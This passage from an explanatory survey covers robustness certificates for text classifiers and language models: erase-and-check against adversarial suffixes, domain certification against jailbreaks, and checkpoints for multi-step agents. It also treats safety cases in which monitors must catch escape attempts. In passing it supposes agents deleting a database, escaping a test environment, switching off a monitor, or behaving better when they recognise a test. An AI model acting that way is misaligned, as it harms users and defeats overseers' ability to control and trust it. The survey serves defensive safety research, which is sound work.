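| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

The Fake-News certificates come close to the exact result, although that test used only 50 articles. Longer texts may be easier to certify, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified them more often on the two data sets where they compared lengths. The method certified an AG-News text in about a hundredth of a second, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds and ran the classifier on up to 85,686 variants. Allowing two edits would raise the number of variants to several billion.

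The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, the constrained networks reached 63% to 67%, while always giving the same answer scores about 56%. In a separate comparison, networks trained without the constraint reached 86% to 89%, but none of their predictions were certified.

Extending the method to language models would require a bound on attention and a bound on how much a single edit can change the sequence of tokens the model reads. One typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues have no method for bounding that change.

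Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it works with any classifier. For text, the noise randomly deletes each character or token of a copy with probability p. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses only random deletions to certify against insertions and replacements as well as deletions. In many copies, the noise deletes everything the attacker changed, so those copies look the same as copies of the original. According to the formula in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), r edits can change a class's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ.

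With p = 0.9 and a winning share of 95%, five edits can remove at most 41 percentage points, which leaves the winner with a majority. Six edits could remove 47 points and end that majority, so the certificate covers at most five edits. However, the classifier receives only about a tenth of each text. That may be enough to recognise the topic of a long article, but the classifier will usually miss a single "not".

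A certificate can also cover a model's internal representations. *WARP* (2026) corrects misclassified examples by changing an inner layer of a language transformer, then uses the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers to certify a radius around each example's internal representation. This avoids having to bound the earlier attention layers. However, the radius doesn't correspond to any number of text edits, so a single typo could move the representation outside it.

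### Certificates for harmful prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the first certificates aimed directly at harmful requests. Its method, erase-and-check, protects a safety filter from attackers who hide a harmful request by adding text to it. In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then erases up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each erasure. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any of the shortened ones as harmful.

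The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original harmful request. The filter will therefore catch the disguised request whenever it would have caught the plain one. It can still miss a paraphrase of the request, because erasing tokens doesn't bring back the original wording.

The program may also reject harmless prompts. For example, erasing the last word of "How do I make a bomb shelter?" leaves a question about how to make a bomb. Wider threat models require many more checks. The program needs about 1,800 checks if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, and more than 10²⁰ if the attacker can scatter those tokens.

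### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) certifies replies instead of prompts. A company might want its chatbot to answer health questions but never explain tax fraud. For a particular unwanted reply y, the specification requires the probability of producing y to stay below a limit ε for every possible prompt, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that nobody has invented yet. A domain certificate gives this guarantee for each reply in a forbidden set.

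Their method, called VALID, adds a second, smaller language model, the guide, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model L proposes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x. VALID accepts the reply only if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k·N

where L(y|x) is the probability the main model gives the reply, G(y) is the probability the guide gives it, and k is a threshold. After a rejection, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then VALID declines to answer. The chance that VALID gives the reply y is at most

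2^(k·N) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear in this bound, because the guide never sees the prompt. An attacker can change L(y|x) but not G(y).

Suppose k is 2. If the main model gives each token of a health answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token. Its base-2 logarithm is 1, which is below k, so VALID accepts the answer. For a reply about tax fraud, the guide might give each token only 0.01. The ratio is then 10 and its logarithm 3.3, which is above k, so VALID rejects the reply. An attacker could look for a prompt that lowers the main model's probability to 0.04 per token, which would let the reply pass. But the main model would then produce a ten-token reply of this kind with a probability of only 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, which equals the certified limit for a single attempt.

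The bound is useful only if the guide assigns the forbidden reply a low enough probability. At k = 2, a guide probability of 0.3 per token gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, and report useful bounds with few additional refusals.

The certificate's main limitation is that it covers forbidden replies one at a time. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per request. The service would handle about 315 million requests a year, so a single reply with that limit would appear at most about once in three years. But if a million different replies could explain the same fraud, and each had a limit of 10⁻⁹, their combined limit would be one in a thousand requests, or 864 replies a day. Emde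 and colleagues certify a finite sample of forbidden replies, because nobody can list them all.

A reply can also be on topic but harmful. A guide trained on medical text may give a fairly high probability to a sentence that recommends ten times the right dose. A general assistant is allowed to discuss almost any subject, so excluding off-topic replies gives little protection.

### Samples of prompts and steps

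A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers can obtain a statistical certificate, using the failure-rate bounds described earlier. To measure bias, for example, the tester could define a large set of paired job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The tester would then draw 1,000 pairs at random and count how often the model treats the two applications differently. If this happens 20 times, the true rate over the whole set is between about 1.2% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence. The same method works for measuring how often a model gives unsafe answers to a defined set of questions.

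This is probably the most practical certificate for a proprietary model, and its specification can concern the answers themselves. But someone has to judge those answers, and if another language model judges them, its mistakes affect the result. Attackers will also look for prompts outside the set, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Agents add a further problem, because an agent that takes many steps may fail after one early mistake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, propose checking an agent's work at regular intervals against information from outside the agent, such as reliable labels or an authorised specification. If each step has probability at least p of being correct when all earlier steps were correct, then the probability that L steps are all correct is at least pᴸ. With p = 0.95, this lower bound falls below one half after 13 steps, so a developer who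 wants to guarantee at least even odds of reaching each check without an error must check at least every 13 steps.

For a task of 100 steps, that means eight checks. If each check repairs an error with probability 99%, the chance that any check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end would reduce that maximum to 1%, but it would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database at step 40. All these figures depend on p, which Li, Liu and colleagues chose for illustration. A developer would have to measure p on similar tasks, and an attacker could lower it, for example by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads.

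### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them.

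That claim is too broad if read literally. A program that gives the same refusal to every prompt has one rule, and no prompt can break it. VALID is also a single rule, and its limit on each listed reply holds for every prompt. The proof must therefore assume a system that responds to open-ended language in open-ended ways and has guardrails meant to exclude harm in general. That fairly describes a general chatbot, but not every system that contains a language model.

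The result also concerns only whether such a prompt exists. It gives attackers no method for finding one, and the prompt may be longer than a particular service accepts. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A certificate for part of the system could help by ruling out some kinds of attack.

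Li, Liu and colleagues prove a different limit on certification: no algorithm can determine in advance whether any given agent will always keep its goal. For any computer program, one can build an agent that follows its authorised goal while running that program in the background, and switches to another goal if the program finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether every such agent keeps its goal could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

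The theorem concerns an algorithm that must give a correct answer, in finite time, for every system in a class that includes all these agents, and must cover an unlimited future. Relaxing any of these requirements removes the obstacle. A certifier that may answer "unknown" can be sound, just as an incomplete verifier for image classifiers is. A guarantee for the next 1,000 steps does not have to cover an unlimited future. A system with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, although this would take far too long for a language model. Developers can also build systems that are easy to certify. Turing's theorem applies to ordinary software too, yet Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in existing libraries.

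Li, Liu and colleagues also show that a monitor cannot certify a claim if the information it has is consistent with the claim being either true or false. Suppose an agent writes a report that cites a paper. If the report would look the same whether or not the paper exists, a monitor that reads only the report must give the same verdict in both cases. Adding more monitors that read the same report doesn't help, but searching a library catalogue does. A certificate for an agent therefore needs a trusted source of facts about the outside world.

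Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a more general limit, that certainty multiplied by scope can never exceed a fixed constant. Certainty is one minus the worst-case probability of error. If he is right, a system that handles a wide range of tasks can't also be provably free of errors. The conjecture fits the certificates above, which guarantee most where the specification is narrow. But it is unproved, and its measure of scope is doubtful. Floridi uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the possible inputs and outputs. A very short program can describe the set of all possible texts, so by this measure a system that accepts any text may have a small scope.

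### What developers offer instead

Developers of the most capable models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain. They also let outside organisations test some models before release. System cards and outside tests can reveal serious faults but cannot prove that the testers found them all.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as test results, design documents, expert judgement or proofs. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used them. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

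A certificate could support some of the smaller claims. Suppose the overall claim is that an agent in training will not damage computers outside its test environment. One smaller claim might be that the software around the agent blocks every unauthorised connection. Engineers could try to prove this, as they do for properties of other software. Another might be that a monitor detects at least 95% of a defined set of escape attempts, which a statistical certificate could support. A third might be that every payment complies with a written policy, which Gabbay's proposed certificates for single actions would cover.

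Other claims cannot be certified in the foreseeable future, so someone must argue for them. These are the claims that the list of dangers is complete, that the defined escape attempts resemble what a capable agent would try, and that the agent did not behave better because it recognised the test. Reviewers will often disagree most about these claims. A certificate for one part may distract from them if readers take it as assurance about the whole.

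The failure limits of certified parts can be multiplied only if the parts fail independently. Suppose the monitor misses at most 5% of attempts and the barrier fails against at most 1%. If the two failures are independent, at most one attempt in 2,000 gets past both. But an agent that finds a flaw in the barrier might use the same flaw to switch off the monitor. Without evidence of independence, the safety case can support only the smaller limit, 1%.

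To find out how much certificates could contribute, independent reviewers could take several hundred published incidents in which a language model or agent caused harm and decide, for each, whether the system had violated a specification that current methods can certify. Certificates could support much of a safety case if most incidents involved unauthorised connections, forbidden actions or other precisely defined faults, but little of it if most involved bad advice, misunderstood goals or deception.

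In a second test, of usefulness, a developer could put certified limits around a current agent and give outside attackers full knowledge of the design. The attackers would look for violations of the specification and, separately, for harm that the specification permits. Meanwhile, ordinary users would do their normal work with the agent. If the attackers found no violations and little permitted harm, and users could still complete nearly all the tasks they could complete without the limits, the case for certifying such agents would be strong. If the attackers easily caused harm without violating the specification, the developer would need a better specification before better proofs could help.
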